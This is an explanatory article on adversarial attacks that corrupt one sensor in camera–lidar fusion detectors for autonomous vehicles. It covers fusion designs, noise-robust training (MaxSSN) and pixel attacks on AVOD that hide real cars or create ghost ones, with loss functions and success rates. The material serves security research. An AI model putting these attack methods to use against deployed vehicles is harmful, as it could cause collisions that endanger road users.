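# Attacks on one sensor alone that defeat camera–lidar fusion detectors

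## How camera–lidar detectors combine two sensors, and why that was expected to protect them

A camera–lidar fusion detector takes camera images and lidar points and outputs 3D boxes around the objects near a vehicle, each with a class (car, pedestrian, cyclist) and a confidence score. Self-driving cars depend on such detectors because the software that plans steering and braking works from a list of objects rather than raw sensor data. Engineers combine the two sensors chiefly for accuracy. Many researchers also expected the combination to protect against attacks, because if someone corrupts one sensor's data, the other still records the street as it is, and the detector can fall back on it. A single-sensor attack directly tests that expectation by changing one sensor's data and leaving the other's untouched.

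### What each sensor records

A camera passively gathers the light that reaches it. *A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI* (2025) lists colour, shape and texture as the things cameras capture well. Each pixel corresponds to one direction in space, but the image holds no measurement of the distance to the surface in that direction. A toy car at two metres and a real one at twenty can fill the same pixels. Camera-only detectors estimate the distance from how large cars usually look.

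Lidar (light detection and ranging) sends out pulses of infrared light and times the echoes. Each pulse travels to a surface and back, so an echo after t seconds means the surface is at distance r = ct/2, where c is the speed of light. An echo after 200 nanoseconds, for example, means 30 metres. The distance and direction together give one point (x, y, z), and a sweep of the surroundings gives a point cloud. The points are accurate but sparse. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that with a 32-beam lidar, fewer than 5% of the features a network extracts from the camera images have a matching lidar point. Lidar also records no colour, so a painted sign and a blank panel of the same shape give much the same points.

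Engineers calibrate the two sensors by measuring the lidar's position and orientation relative to the camera. Software can then project any lidar point onto the pixel that shows the same surface. Software cannot map a pixel back to a single lidar point, because each pixel corresponds to a whole line of possible points, and every fusion design has to deal with this asymmetry.

*Frustum PointNets for 3D Object Detection from RGB-D Data* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes an object by its class and a box defined by seven numbers: three for its centre, three for its height, width and length, and one for its heading. The box covers the whole object even when part of it is hidden, so a detector often has to infer more than its sensors recorded.

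### One car through three detectors

Suppose a car stands 20 metres ahead, with a building some way behind it.

In cascaded fusion, the output of one sensor's detector determines which of the other sensor's data the system examines. In the Frustum PointNet of Qi and colleagues, an ordinary image detector first draws a 2D box around the car and labels it. The system extends the box into a frustum, the pyramid-shaped region of space that projects into the box, and collects every lidar point inside. Some of these points come from the car and others from the road or a building. A second network estimates the probability that each point belongs to the object, using the image label as a hint about its shape, and the system drops the points that do not belong. A small network then shifts the remaining points so that the car's estimated centre lies at the origin, and a final network computes the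 box in 3D. The design assumes that each frustum contains exactly one object of interest. No network processes the lidar points in regions where the image detector finds nothing.

In feature-level fusion, a network combines intermediate features from both sensors, the numbers its early layers compute from the raw data, before it detects anything. BEVFusion does this on a bird's-eye-view (BEV) map, a grid of the ground seen from above. On the lidar side, an encoder turns the points into features and flattens them vertically, so the car appears as a compact mark 20 metres ahead. A camera image doesn't record distance, so for each cell of the processed image, the network predicts a probability for each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 metres. If a cell has the feature vector f, and distance d has probability p_d, the system places the vector p_d·f at distance d along the cell's line of sight.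 The car's image features therefore spread along a line, most heavily near 20 metres if the prediction is good. Six cameras yield about 2 million weighted points per frame.

The system adds up the weighted points within each grid square, stacks the resulting map on the lidar map, and passes both through convolutional layers, which also even out small misalignments caused by wrong depth estimates. Output layers mark the centres of objects and compute size, heading and velocity. At no stage does a camera detection or a lidar detection exist that one could hold against the other. (Two models bear this name. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, label a separate design from the same year BEVFusion-PKU.)

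Decision-level fusion combines the sensors at the latest stage, after each sensor's own detector has produced its detections. The usual example is Baidu's Apollo, an open-source driving system. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes Apollo's camera and lidar networks as separate models whose outputs are combined only by hard-coded rules for matching and prioritising. When both networks detect the car ahead, a rule has to establish that the two detections are of the same car. One common test, defined formally in *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), projects the lidar box into the image and checks whether the area it shares with the camera box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, exceeds a threshold. Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, which documents an older version that merged lidar with radar, describes matching by distance instead. The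 software pairs new detections with entries already on its list of objects so that the total distance is smallest, then updates each paired entry and adds a new one for each unpaired detection.

Cao and colleagues suggest that fusing with hand-written rules rather than a trained network lets developers replace either model without changing the other, trace an error to its origin and write safety requirements directly into the code. Fusion inside a network combines the sensors' data more deeply and can be more accurate. Malawade, Mortlock and Al Faruque write that early fusion fails when sensor data are noisy or obscured, while late fusion gives worse estimates because it cannot draw on features from several sensors. Both approaches remain in use. Intel's *Sensor Fusion for Traffic Management*, a software package for monitoring roads, offers one pipeline that fuses after detection and another,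 based on BEVFusion, for higher accuracy.

The terms for fusion designs are not fully settled. "Early" fusion usually means fusion before detection, and "late" fusion means fusion after it. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) call Apollo's design "integrated semantic fusion".

Three more feature-level detectors recur in the attack experiments. Ku, Mozifian and colleagues (2017) presented AVOD in *Joint 3D Proposal Generation and Object Detection from View Aggregation*. It feeds image and lidar features to one network that proposes candidate boxes and to another that refines and classifies them. TransFusion starts from candidate objects in 3D space and adds image features to them through cross-attention, a mechanism that enriches one set of features with a learned, weighted selection from another.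 DeepInteraction also uses cross-attention to combine features from the two sensors.

### Scores, datasets and the vocabulary of attack

Researchers test detectors on recorded drives in which people have marked the correct boxes around objects. KITTI consists of synchronised camera images and lidar scans with 2D and 3D boxes. The larger nuScenes has 40,157 annotated samples, each with one scan from a 32-beam lidar and six camera images that together cover 360 degrees.

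A false positive is a detected object that is not there, and it may cause emergency braking or a sudden lane change. A false negative is a real object that the detector misses, which may cause a collision. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. If a street holds 10 cars and the detector outputs 12 boxes, of which 9 are right, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.9. Both depend on the confidence threshold a box must meet to count. With a lower threshold, the detector generally finds more cars but makes more mistakes, and the results at all thresholds trace a curve of precision against recall. Average precision (AP) is the area under that curve for one class, given from 0 to 1 or as a percentage, and mAP is the mean AP over all classes. KITTI counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true box enough, whereas nuScenes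 uses the distance between the two boxes' centres on the ground.

Developers combine cameras and lidar because doing so makes detection more accurate. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues on the nuScenes test set, the camera-only BEVFormer reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 44.5% and the lidar-only CenterPoint reached 60.3%. The fusion detectors TransFusion and BEVFusion reached 68.9% and 70.2%, respectively.

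An adversarial perturbation is a change to the input that an attacker computes in order to make a model fail. In the digital form, the attacker replaces an image x with x + δ, where δ is small enough to escape notice but pushes the output as far as possible in the wrong direction. An adversarial patch drops the limit on size and accepts a limit on place. The attacker may change the pixels at will, but only within one region:

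x′ = x ⊙ (1 − M) + p ⊙ M

Here p is the pattern, M is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. An attacker can print such a patch and stick it to a car or lay it on the road, though a pattern that works in a digital image may fail when it is printed, seen from a distance or seen in changing light. The equivalent attack on lidar is spoofing, in which the attacker sends light pulses into the sensor so that it records points where nothing stands or loses points where something does.

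Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which change to the input raises the error fastest. Cao and colleagues assume this access, arguing that an attacker could buy or rent the vehicle and reverse-engineer its software, or choose a target that runs open-source code. A black-box attacker has to succeed without the parameters, so a successful black-box attack is more worrying, other things equal.

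### The redundancy argument

Fusion was expected to work as a defence because people assumed that the sensors fail for different reasons, that an attacker reaches only one of them, and that the other corrects the error. Cao and colleagues, who set out to undermine this view, describe fusion as a widely recognised general defence against attacks on perception, and *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) still says that combining cameras, lidar and radar makes a system more resilient.

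The best supported of the three is that the sensors fail for different reasons. TU Berlin's teaching text *Multi-Modal Fusion* states that cameras fail in fog, darkness and glare, while lidar degrades in rain. Deliberate interference also affects the sensors differently. A sticker changes a surface's colour but hardly alters its shape, so it can mislead an image network while leaving the point cloud almost unchanged. Laser pulses aimed at a lidar add false points, and when Cao and colleagues wrote, nobody had studied whether such pulses could also fool a camera's detection model.

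Because of these differences, engineers expect the two sensors to rarely fail together. If each sensor misses one car in a hundred, and the misses are independent, both miss the same car once in ten thousand. The Apollo documentation applies this reasoning to a narrower case, the several velocity measurements that its tracker takes from one object, which should all fail together far less often than any single one fails. But this arithmetic describes accidental failures. An attacker chooses the moment, the object and the sensor, so the sensor's ordinary failure rate is a poor guide to the risk.

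The assumption that an attacker reaches only one sensor rests on the effort of attacking both. Combining a sticker for the camera with a laser for the lidar costs more, is easier to notice and requires precise timing. Cao and colleagues instead attacked both sensors with a single object. They altered the shape of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car, because reshaping an object changes both the lidar points and the camera pixels. In 100 KITTI scenes with the object rendered into both data streams, at least 91% of attempts hid it from both the camera model and the lidar model. In a driving simulator, a vehicle controlled by Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. These results are strong evidence against relying on one sensor to escape the attack, but they don't show what happens when one does.

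The last premise, that the untouched sensor corrects the error, is weaker than it sounds. Cao and colleagues say only that, as long as one source remains unattacked, there always exists a *possible* fusion algorithm that could use it to detect or prevent the attack. The algorithm in the car may not be one that does. Developers train a detector such as BEVFusion to score well on recorded drives, in which both sensors recorded the same street. A network can do very well on these drives by relying on whichever features are most informative, without learning what to do when one sensor's data are false. Experiments are needed to find out whether it learns this anyway.

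### Two sensors cannot outvote each other

Decision-level fusion makes it easy to see the difficulty that arises when an attacker controls one sensor. Suppose each sensor's detector gives only a yes or no for one spot on the road, and the system combines the two answers with a simple rule. An "either" rule accepts an object if at least one detector finds it, and a "both" rule accepts it only if both do.

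| On the road | The attack | Camera | Lidar | "Either" rule | "Both" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Adds false lidar points | no | yes | Ghost object | Correct |
| A car | Hides it from the camera | no | yes | Correct | Car missed |
| Nothing | Makes the camera detector find a car | yes | no | Ghost object | Correct |
| A car | Hides it from the lidar | yes | no | Correct | Car missed |

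Attacking one sensor is enough to create ghost objects under the "either" rule, or to make a car vanish under the "both" rule. The rules also involve a tradeoff when there is no attack. If each detector independently finds 95% of cars, "either" finds 99.75% and "both" finds only 90.25%, but "either" also keeps the false alarms from both sensors.

No rule that uses only a yes-or-no answer from each sensor can reliably resist attacks on both. When an attacker adds false lidar points to an empty road, the camera detects no car and the lidar detects one. The answers are the same when a patch hides a real car from the camera, so the rule must treat the two situations alike and will be wrong in one of them. Always following the lidar protects against camera attacks but leaves the detector open to lidar spoofing, and choosing at random divides the errors between the two cases. Two sensors that disagree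 give no majority, but a third independent sensor, such as the radar that real vehicles often carry, would let two correct answers outvote a false one.

Fusion can therefore protect a detector only if there is some further reason to trust one sensor over the other in a given case. Confidence scores, the raw data, earlier frames and physics (a solid car blocks lidar pulses that would otherwise reach the road behind it) may provide such a reason, because they all carry more information than a yes or no. The example shows only that adding a second sensor is not enough by itself, so fusion may still help against an attack on one sensor.

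Real systems contain versions of these rules. The older lidar–radar version of Apollo keeps an object on its list as long as at least one sensor's result survives. This "either" rule helps prevent missed cars but leaves the system vulnerable to ghost objects. Frustum PointNet is closer to a "both" rule, because a lidar object can appear only where the camera detector has already drawn a box. In BEVFusion, trained weights take the place of an explicit rule, and nobody can tell from them in advance which sensor will prevail when the two conflict.

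### How few attack studies examine fusion

Despite the confidence in fusion, few researchers had attacked it. In April 2026 Khan and colleagues published a systematisation of attacks on the perception of self-driving vehicles. They began with 124 candidate papers and kept 48 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 17 cover attacks on camera perception, 17 on lidar perception and 7 on radar. Only 7 cover attacks on systems that fuse sensors, and 3 of those attacks go through a single sensor. One of the 3 concerns GPS signals and the vehicle's estimate of its own position, which leaves two studies that directly address single-sensor attacks on camera–lidar detectors, the lidar spoofing of Hallyburton and colleagues and the image patches of Cheng and colleagues.

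The collection is incomplete. It omits Kim and Ghosh (2019), who added random noise to the inputs of a fusion model, and Park and colleagues (2021), who changed image pixels digitally. Cheng and colleagues cite both as earlier work on corrupted camera input. A few omissions hardly change the proportions, however. Khan and colleagues also found that researchers who defeat a single sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing whether it would withstand the same attack, which helps to explain these proportions.

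## Random noise on one sensor: the linear model and the AVOD experiment of 2019

*On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) was the first formal treatment of the problem, though it dealt with random noise, such as a faulty sensor might produce, rather than an attack. Kim and Ghosh studied single-source robustness, which is how well a fusion model performs when noise corrupts any single input. Other researchers had already trained a fusion network on randomly corrupted data. Kim and Ghosh added a mathematical explanation of why fusion can fail and derived their training method from it.

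"On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models" attributes the extra accuracy of fusion mainly to information that only one sensor records, and the hoped-for protection against noise on one sensor to information that both record. A model can therefore gain all of the extra accuracy with very little protection.

### Perfect on clean data, fragile under noise

Suppose a model has to predict a number y from two sources. Source 1 alone records z1, source 2 alone records z2, and both record z3. With a camera and a lidar, z1 might be colour, z2 depth, and z3 whatever marks something out as an object in both kinds of data. The true relationship is

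y = β1·z1 + β2·z2 + β3·z3

The model receives z3 twice, once from each source, so it has two weights for it. Call them g1 and g2:

f = (β1·z1 + g1·z3) + (β2·z2 + g2·z3), with g1 + g2 = β3

On clean data the two copies of z3 are identical, so every split of β3 into g1 and g2 gives exactly the right answer, and testing on clean data cannot distinguish a good split from a bad one.

Adding noise to only one source does distinguish them. For example, suppose β1 = β2 = 1 and β3 = 10, and 0.5 is added to every component of that source.

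| Weights on the shared part (g1, g2) | Error with noise on source 1 | Error with noise on source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 4.5 = 5 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 | 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 |
| 10 and 0 | 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |

A fault in source 1 barely affects the model with weights 1 and 9, but the same fault in source 2 makes it badly wrong. An even split reduces the worst error from 5 to 3. But the two errors add up to 6 in every row, so changing the split reduces one error only by increasing the other. The intact source always holds a perfect copy of z3. If the system could detect which source was faulty, it could put the whole weight of 10 on the intact copy and be wrong by only 0.5, but fixed weights don't allow that.

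Kim and Ghosh note in a footnote that ordinary least-squares regression, given enough data, would produce the even split by itself. The linear example therefore proves that an error-free model can be fragile, but not that training produces fragile models.

### How a change in one feature spreads

A detector works with thousands of features rather than three, but noise enters it in much the same way. Cheng and colleagues give a small example for fusion by concatenation, in which the network stacks the features of both sensors and computes weighted sums of the whole stack. Take two image features a1 and a2 and three lidar features b1, b2 and b3. Each fused feature is

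c_i = w_i1·a1 + w_i2·a2 + w_i3·b1 + w_i4·b2 + w_i5·b3

If something in the image changes a1 by Δ, each fused feature c_i changes by w_i1·Δ. For example, if Δ = 2 and the weights on a1 in three fused features are 0.5, −0.1 and 0, those features change by 1, −0.2 and 0. The lidar terms stay correct, but the sum does not use them to cancel the error.

Cheng and colleagues offer this calculation as a demonstration that attacks through one sensor are possible, and it shows only that. The size of the effect depends on the weights, and a design that passed only a2 to the fusion step would block the change completely. The calculation also covers only one layer, and later layers may shrink or enlarge the shift.

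AVOD, the detector in Kim and Ghosh's experiment, normally averages features instead of stacking them. Ku and colleagues gave it two feature extractors of the same design, one for the image and one for a bird's-eye-view map of the lidar points. For each candidate box, the network crops the matching region from both feature maps and averages the crops element by element, both when it proposes boxes and when it refines them. Averaging fixes each sensor's weight at one half, so a change of Δ in an image feature changes the fused feature by Δ/2, however unreliable the image is.

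### Training against the worse of two faults

Kim and Ghosh's remedy is a loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. They call it MaxSSN, for maximum single source noise. If L is the detector's usual loss and ε_i is noise added to source i, then

L_MaxSSN = max over i of L(y, f(x1, …, x_i + ε_i, …, x_n))

For a camera and a lidar, this means computing the loss once with noise on the camera only and once with noise on the lidar only, then training on whichever loss is currently larger.

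Adding noise to both sensors at once would be simpler, but the linear model shows why the result can differ. Suppose the noise in each component is independent, with mean zero and variance σ². Noise on source 1 gives an expected squared error of σ²(β1² + g1²), and noise on source 2 gives σ²(β2² + g2²). With noise on both, the two errors add up. An even split between g1 and g2 always minimizes this sum, but the larger of the two errors may be smallest at an uneven split.

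For example, let β1 = 1, β2 = 7 and β3 = 10, so that source 2 has much more private information to lose. These are the errors in units of σ²:

| Weights on the shared part (g1, g2) | Noise on source 1 | Noise on source 2 | Noise on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 26 | 74 | 100 |
| 7.4 and 2.6 | 55.76 | 55.76 | 111.52 |

Training with noise on both sources would give the first row, because 100 is less than 111.52. MaxSSN gives the second, where neither fault does more than 55.76 in damage. It puts less weight on the shared information in source 2, because noise in that source already does more damage through the private part. When the private parts matter equally, as in the earlier example, both methods split the weight evenly.

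In a deep network nobody knows which parameters handle the shared information, so Kim and Ghosh train the whole network with one of two algorithms. TrainSSN alternates between noisy and clean steps. On a noisy step it runs the same batch through the network twice, with noise on a different sensor each time, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the larger loss. The clean steps are meant to preserve accuracy on clean data. TrainSSNAlt saves time by adding noise to only one sensor on each noisy step, alternating between camera and lidar. It never compares the two losses, so it lowers something closer to their average than their maximum. For comparison, they also train with noise on both sensors at once, a method they call TrainASN.

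Their other proposal changes the network itself. The latent ensemble layer replaces AVOD's averaging with learned mixing. It stacks the image channels and lidar channels, and computes each output channel as

φ(w_1·z_1 + w_2·z_2 + … + w_d·z_d)

where z_k is one channel's feature map, w_k is a learned weight, and φ sets negative values to zero. So far this resembles the concatenation in Cheng and colleagues' example. The difference is a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them towards zero. If the image weights in an output channel do reach zero, then wΔ is zero too, and camera noise can't enter that channel. Averaging, by contrast, always mixes the first image channel with the first lidar channel, the second with the second, and so on, whether or not they carry related information.

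### The results on AVOD

Kim and Ghosh trained AVOD to detect cars in 3,712 KITTI frames and tested it on another 3,769. They added normally distributed noise to either every colour value in the image or all three coordinates of every lidar point. The image noise had a standard deviation of about 191 on a scale of 0 to 255, enough to shift roughly half of the values by more than half the scale. The lidar noise had a standard deviation of 15 centimetres, one and a half times the width of a cell in the grid on which AVOD maps the points.

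They scored each model by minAP, the lower of the two AP scores obtained by corrupting each sensor in turn, and maxDiffAP, the gap between those scores. The sum of minAP and maxDiffAP is the AP score for the sensor whose corruption did less harm. The table shows 3D AP in per cent for KITTI's "easy" cars, which are large and clearly visible, and for its "moderate" ones.

| Fusion layer | Noise in training | Easy: clean | Easy: worse sensor noisy (minAP) | Easy: other sensor noisy | Moderate: clean | Moderate: worse sensor noisy (minAP) |
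|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | None | 76.41 | 47.41 | 74.1 | 72.74 | 41.84 |
| Averaging | Both sensors at once | 75.96 | 61.53 | 76.0 | 66.68 | 52.72 |
| Averaging | TrainSSN | 76.28 | 71.65 | 75.4 | 67.10 | 62.14 |
| Averaging | TrainSSNAlt | 77.46 | 71.66 | 77.2 | 67.61 | 57.61 |
| Latent ensemble | None | 77.79 | 61.97 | 65.7 | 67.69 | 53.95 |
| Latent ensemble | Both sensors at once | 75.00 | 74.24 | 75.8 | 64.75 | 58.25 |
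| Latent ensemble | TrainSSN | 74.25 | 68.16 | 72.8 | 65.00 | 60.39 |
| Latent ensemble | TrainSSNAlt | 76.04 | 68.63 | 73.3 | 66.42 | 55.48 |

Ordinary training produced a lopsided model like the one in the linear example. Noise on one sensor lowered AVOD's AP on easy cars by 29 points, while noise on the other lowered it by about 2. Kim and Ghosh don't say which sensor was more vulnerable, and the answer might depend on the noise used, since there is no natural way to equate a shift in colour with a shift in position. The intact sensor still helped, since AP was 47.41 with noise on only the more vulnerable sensor and 28.08 with noise on both.

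TrainSSN raised the worse score from 47.41 to 71.65, and the score for the other sensor also rose slightly. Both scores could not have improved in the linear model, where protecting one source always exposed the other. A deep network has more freedom because it can learn features that are robust to noise. Kim and Ghosh tested this explanation by freezing the feature extractors and retraining only the later layers with TrainSSN, and the worse score then reached only 62.46.

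The latent ensemble layer behaves more like the linear model. Trained without noise, it raised the worse score from 47.41 to 61.97 but lowered the better one from about 74 to about 66. Much of the layer's own effect is therefore to divide the damage more evenly between the two scores.

Making the detector more robust also lowered its accuracy on clean data for moderate cars. AP there fell from 72.74 to 67.10 using TrainSSN with averaging, and to 67.69 with the new layer alone. Kim and Ghosh write that their methods preserve the original performance, which is true of TrainSSN with averaging on easy cars.

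It is less clear that the gains come from MaxSSN itself. With averaging, TrainSSN easily beat training with noise on both sensors. With the latent ensemble layer, training with noise on both sensors did better on easy cars (74.24 against 68.16) and slightly worse on moderate cars. The theory did poorly with concatenation, the design closest to its linear model. The AVOD that used concatenation had the highest clean score on easy cars (78.40) but the lowest score with one noisy sensor (31.23). Retraining its later layers with noise on both sensors raised that low score to 68.21, compared with 64.39 for TrainSSN. Kim and Ghosh suggest that a deep network learns its features and its fusion weights together, whereas the linear model takes the features as given. The experiment provides much stronger evidence for training with noise than for any particular way of adding it.

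A second test removed data instead of adding noise. Kim and Ghosh kept 16 of the lidar's 64 lasers or, to match that loss, blacked out three of every four rows of the image. They report this test only for the latent ensemble layer. On easy cars, the lower of the two scores was 61.70 after ordinary training and 73.33 after TrainSSN, and the gap between the scores shrank from 11.71 points to 0.94. Training with both sensors downsampled raised the lower score only to 65.74, so MaxSSN had a clear advantage here.

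Both tests used the same kind of corruption that the models had trained on. A car's developers can't count on that, and Kim and Ghosh did not test whether a detector hardened against Gaussian noise also copes with missing lasers. NeurIPS accepted the paper, but the meta-reviewer called it borderline (NeurIPS, 2019). The reviewers found the approach novel but wanted more theoretical analysis and questioned whether the method would generalise to more complex scenarios.

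### Random noise on newer detectors

Later measurements confirm that detectors differ in which sensor they can least afford to lose. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, bring together results for several fusion detectors on versions of KITTI and nuScenes with standardised corruptions. These are the scores with Gaussian noise on one sensor:

| Detector | Score | Clean | Noise on lidar | Noise on camera |
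|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPNet | KITTI car AP | 82.72 | 60.88 | 80.64 |
| LoGoNet | KITTI car AP | 85.04 | 61.85 | 84.29 |
| MVX-Net | KITTI car AP | 78.59 | 72.20 | 70.48 |
| Focals Conv-F | KITTI car AP | 85.92 | 81.45 | 81.37 |
| BEVFusion | nuScenes mAP | 68.45 | 60.64 | 64.44 |
| DeepInteraction | nuScenes mAP | 69.90 | 57.46 | 66.52 |
| MoME | nuScenes mAP | 71.19 | 69.97 | 62.12 |

Like AVOD, EPNet and LoGoNet are lopsided, losing more than 20 points to lidar noise and almost nothing to camera noise. Focals Conv-F loses about the same to both. MoME's developers trained it to cope with sensor failures by sending each candidate object to a camera, lidar or joint sub-network. It loses very little to lidar noise but 9 points to camera noise, though its figures are for the second of five noise levels, while the other rows average all five. All of these drops are smaller than AVOD's 29 points,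 but the noise levels differ from Kim and Ghosh's, so the comparison does not establish that newer designs are more robust.

In newer models, lidar faults tend to do more harm than camera faults. Cheng and colleagues randomised a growing share of the camera pixels or the lidar points in a small part of nuScenes, and their fusion models deteriorated considerably more when the lidar lost information. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports the same for fog, snow and motion blur. It also finds that corrupting both sensors does more harm than corrupting one, so an intact sensor still limits the damage, as it did in AVOD.

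Developers still train for such faults. *MambaFusion* (2026) uses modality dropout at a rate of 0.15, randomly withholding one sensor's features during training. Thai and colleagues leave the detector unchanged and train small add-on modules to correct corrupted features before fusion. On Focals Conv-F, the modules raised average AP over 20 kinds of corruption from 73.65 to 77.01, but the gain for Gaussian noise on the lidar was only one point.

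### From random noise to a deliberate attacker

Kim and Ghosh also analysed an attacker on paper, in an appendix. They turned the linear model into a classifier that answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of f. The attacker may change each component of one source by at most ε, and chooses the direction of every change so as to push f towards the wrong answer. A component with weight w then moves f by ε|w|, and all these shifts add up. An attack on source 1 moves f by

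ε(‖β1‖₁ + ‖g1‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The errors of 1 and 5 in the first table are of exactly this kind, because there the noise pushed every component the same way.

The best defence against an attack on either source is again to balance the two sums. Kim and Ghosh conclude that if neither source's private information outweighs the other's by more than the shared part, ordinary adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks against both sources at once, can protect just as well as training against single-source attacks, though it is not guaranteed to. In the first example, an attack on both sources moves f by 6 for every row of the table, so training against it may reach the balanced weights of 5 and 5 but does not favour them over weights of 1 and 9.

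The same formulas show why a noise test is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Random changes partly cancel, whereas an attacker can choose changes that all move f in the same direction. Suppose an input has 10,000 components, each with weight 0.01, and each is changed by 0.5. Changes in random directions typically move f by about 0.5 · 0.01 · √10,000 = 0.5, while changes in directions chosen by an attacker move it by 0.5 · 0.01 · 10,000 = 50, a hundred times as much. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of components, which is very large for images.

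AVOD could therefore score below 47.41 under attack. The image noise in the experiment was far too strong to overlook, and a computed change may do more harm while being much fainter.

Kim and Ghosh treated the adversarial case only in theory, as Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) note in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*. Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) reported the first attacks on AVOD itself in *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, and found that MaxSSN training and the latent ensemble layer gave only partial protection. They also compared random noise with adversarial patterns by placing patches on vehicles in the camera image and leaving the lidar data unchanged. Patches of random noise never hid a vehicle from AVOD, while a single computed pattern in the same positions succeeded 64% of the time.

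## Pixel changes that hide cars from AVOD

Park and colleagues changed only the camera image given to AVOD and left the lidar points unaltered. They chose the image partly because AVOD relies more on lidar, which makes lidar attacks easier, and partly because they considered camera attacks more realistic. They excluded cascaded detectors such as Frustum PointNet because hiding a car from the image detector in those systems hides it from the whole system. AVOD does not depend on an image detector in this way, because each of its two stages uses features from both sensors.

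The attacker in these experiments is white-box, but may not alter the model or the steps that clean up its output.

### Lowering every box around a car

AVOD's first stage, the region-proposal network, picks out 300 candidate boxes that may contain a car. The second stage gives each candidate a class score between 0 and 1, and the detector outputs those above a threshold. Several candidates usually surround the same car, so the attacker has to push all of them below the threshold. Park and colleagues do this by minimising

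L(w + δ, B) = Σ C(w + δ, b) + ε · D(w + δ, w), with the sum over all boxes b in B

Here w is the original image, δ is the change to its pixels, B is the set of candidate boxes around the car, and C is the class score of one box. D is the Euclidean distance between the altered and original images, so the last term, weighted by ε, penalises visible changes. A larger ε keeps the change fainter but makes the car harder to hide, so a binary search is used to find a suitable value.

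The attacker cannot see B. Before AVOD outputs its detections, non-maximum suppression removes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one by more than a set limit. Ku and colleagues set this limit at 1%, so normally only one box per car remains. Some earlier attacks on image detectors changed the suppression step to reveal the removed boxes, but the rules of this experiment forbid that.

The solution is a greedy procedure that always attacks the highest-scoring box in the output. Suppose three boxes around a car score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The output contains only the first, so the attacker lowers its score. Once that score drops below 0.8, the second box replaces the first and becomes the new target, and the third follows in the same way. The procedure ends when no box around the car passes the threshold. Without restrictions, it removes every object in the image. To hide one particular car,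 the attacker restricts the changes with a mask and attacks the top k boxes at once.

### Creating a car that is not there

A ghost needs a high score, so the spoofing attack reverses the sign of the class-score term. That is not enough by itself, because the second stage scores only the boxes that the region-proposal network passes on. For each scene, AVOD starts from 80,000 to 100,000 possible boxes, and the attacker has to get the desired one among the 300 that survive. The loss therefore has a term for each stage:

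L_spoof = L_RPN + α · L_Stage2

Park and colleagues weighted the region-proposal term much more heavily. They also allowed ghosts only where the lidar had recorded points, because a developer could easily filter out boxes in empty space. AVOD already discards such boxes before scoring them.

### Results on 3,000 scenes

Park and colleagues drew 3,000 random samples from KITTI, in which AVOD had detected 10,920 vehicles and 7,585 pedestrians and cyclists. These are the success rates:

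| Attack | Vehicles | Pedestrians and cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a real object | 94.17% | 97.11% |
| Creating a ghost | 89.1% | 91.33% |

AVOD no longer detected about 10,280 of the vehicles, although the lidar points on them were intact. The attack's loss function penalizes large pixel changes but does not cap them, so the percentages include successful attacks regardless of how much they distorted the image.

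The median distortion per pixel was roughly 0.28 for hiding an object and over 1.3 for creating one. Park and colleagues attribute the gap to AVOD's reliance on lidar, and the detector's two-stage design may explain how this works. An attacker can hide a real car by making it fail at either stage, but a ghost car has to pass both. The image also seems to matter little when the first stage proposes cars. When Ku and colleagues built a version of AVOD whose region-proposal network used lidar alone, it proposed cars just as well and reached the same final AP of 74.1. An attacker who changes only the image therefore probably has little influence over whether the first stage proposes a ghost car.

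The same team had tried the disappearance attack on a smaller scale a year earlier, in *Crafting Adversarial Examples on 3D Object Detection Sensor Fusion Models* (Park, Chen and Mao, 2020), and hid 113 of 119 vehicles. Nearby vehicles needed more total distortion than distant ones, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after they divided the distortion by the vehicle's area in the image.

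### One patch for many vehicles

These attacks compute a new change for every image, which would be hard to do on a road. Park and colleagues therefore looked for a single patch that would hide any vehicle carrying it. The usual method, expectation over transformation, optimises a patch over many rotated, resized or otherwise altered copies of an image, so that it works on average. With a fusion detector, each altered image would need a matching alteration of the lidar data. They avoided this by using different KITTI vehicles in place of altered copies, and searched for the patch δ that minimises the average of

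L(P(w, δ))

over a set of images w, where P pastes the patch onto the vehicles in an image and resizes it to fit. AVOD cannot process several images together, so they improved the patch on one image, carried it over to the next, and went through the whole set 25 times.

The patch hid 64.03% of vehicles. Patches of random noise in the same places hid none, so covering part of the vehicle does not explain the result. But the team optimised and scored the patch on the KITTI validation set, and reported no test on vehicles left out of the optimisation. The result shows that one pattern can hide many cars, but not how well it would work on a new car.

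### Mixing the image of one street with the lidar of another

To find out which sensor AVOD relies on, Park and colleagues paired every image from 600 scenes with every lidar scan, making 360,000 pairs. In all but 600 of these pairs, the image and the scan came from different scenes. The researchers counted an object as correctly identified if AVOD drew its box where the object was in the lidar scan. By this measure, AVOD found 91% of the objects despite the conflicting images. Of all the boxes it drew, 19% matched no labelled object, but without the same figure for matching pairs, it is unclear how many of those errors the mixing caused.

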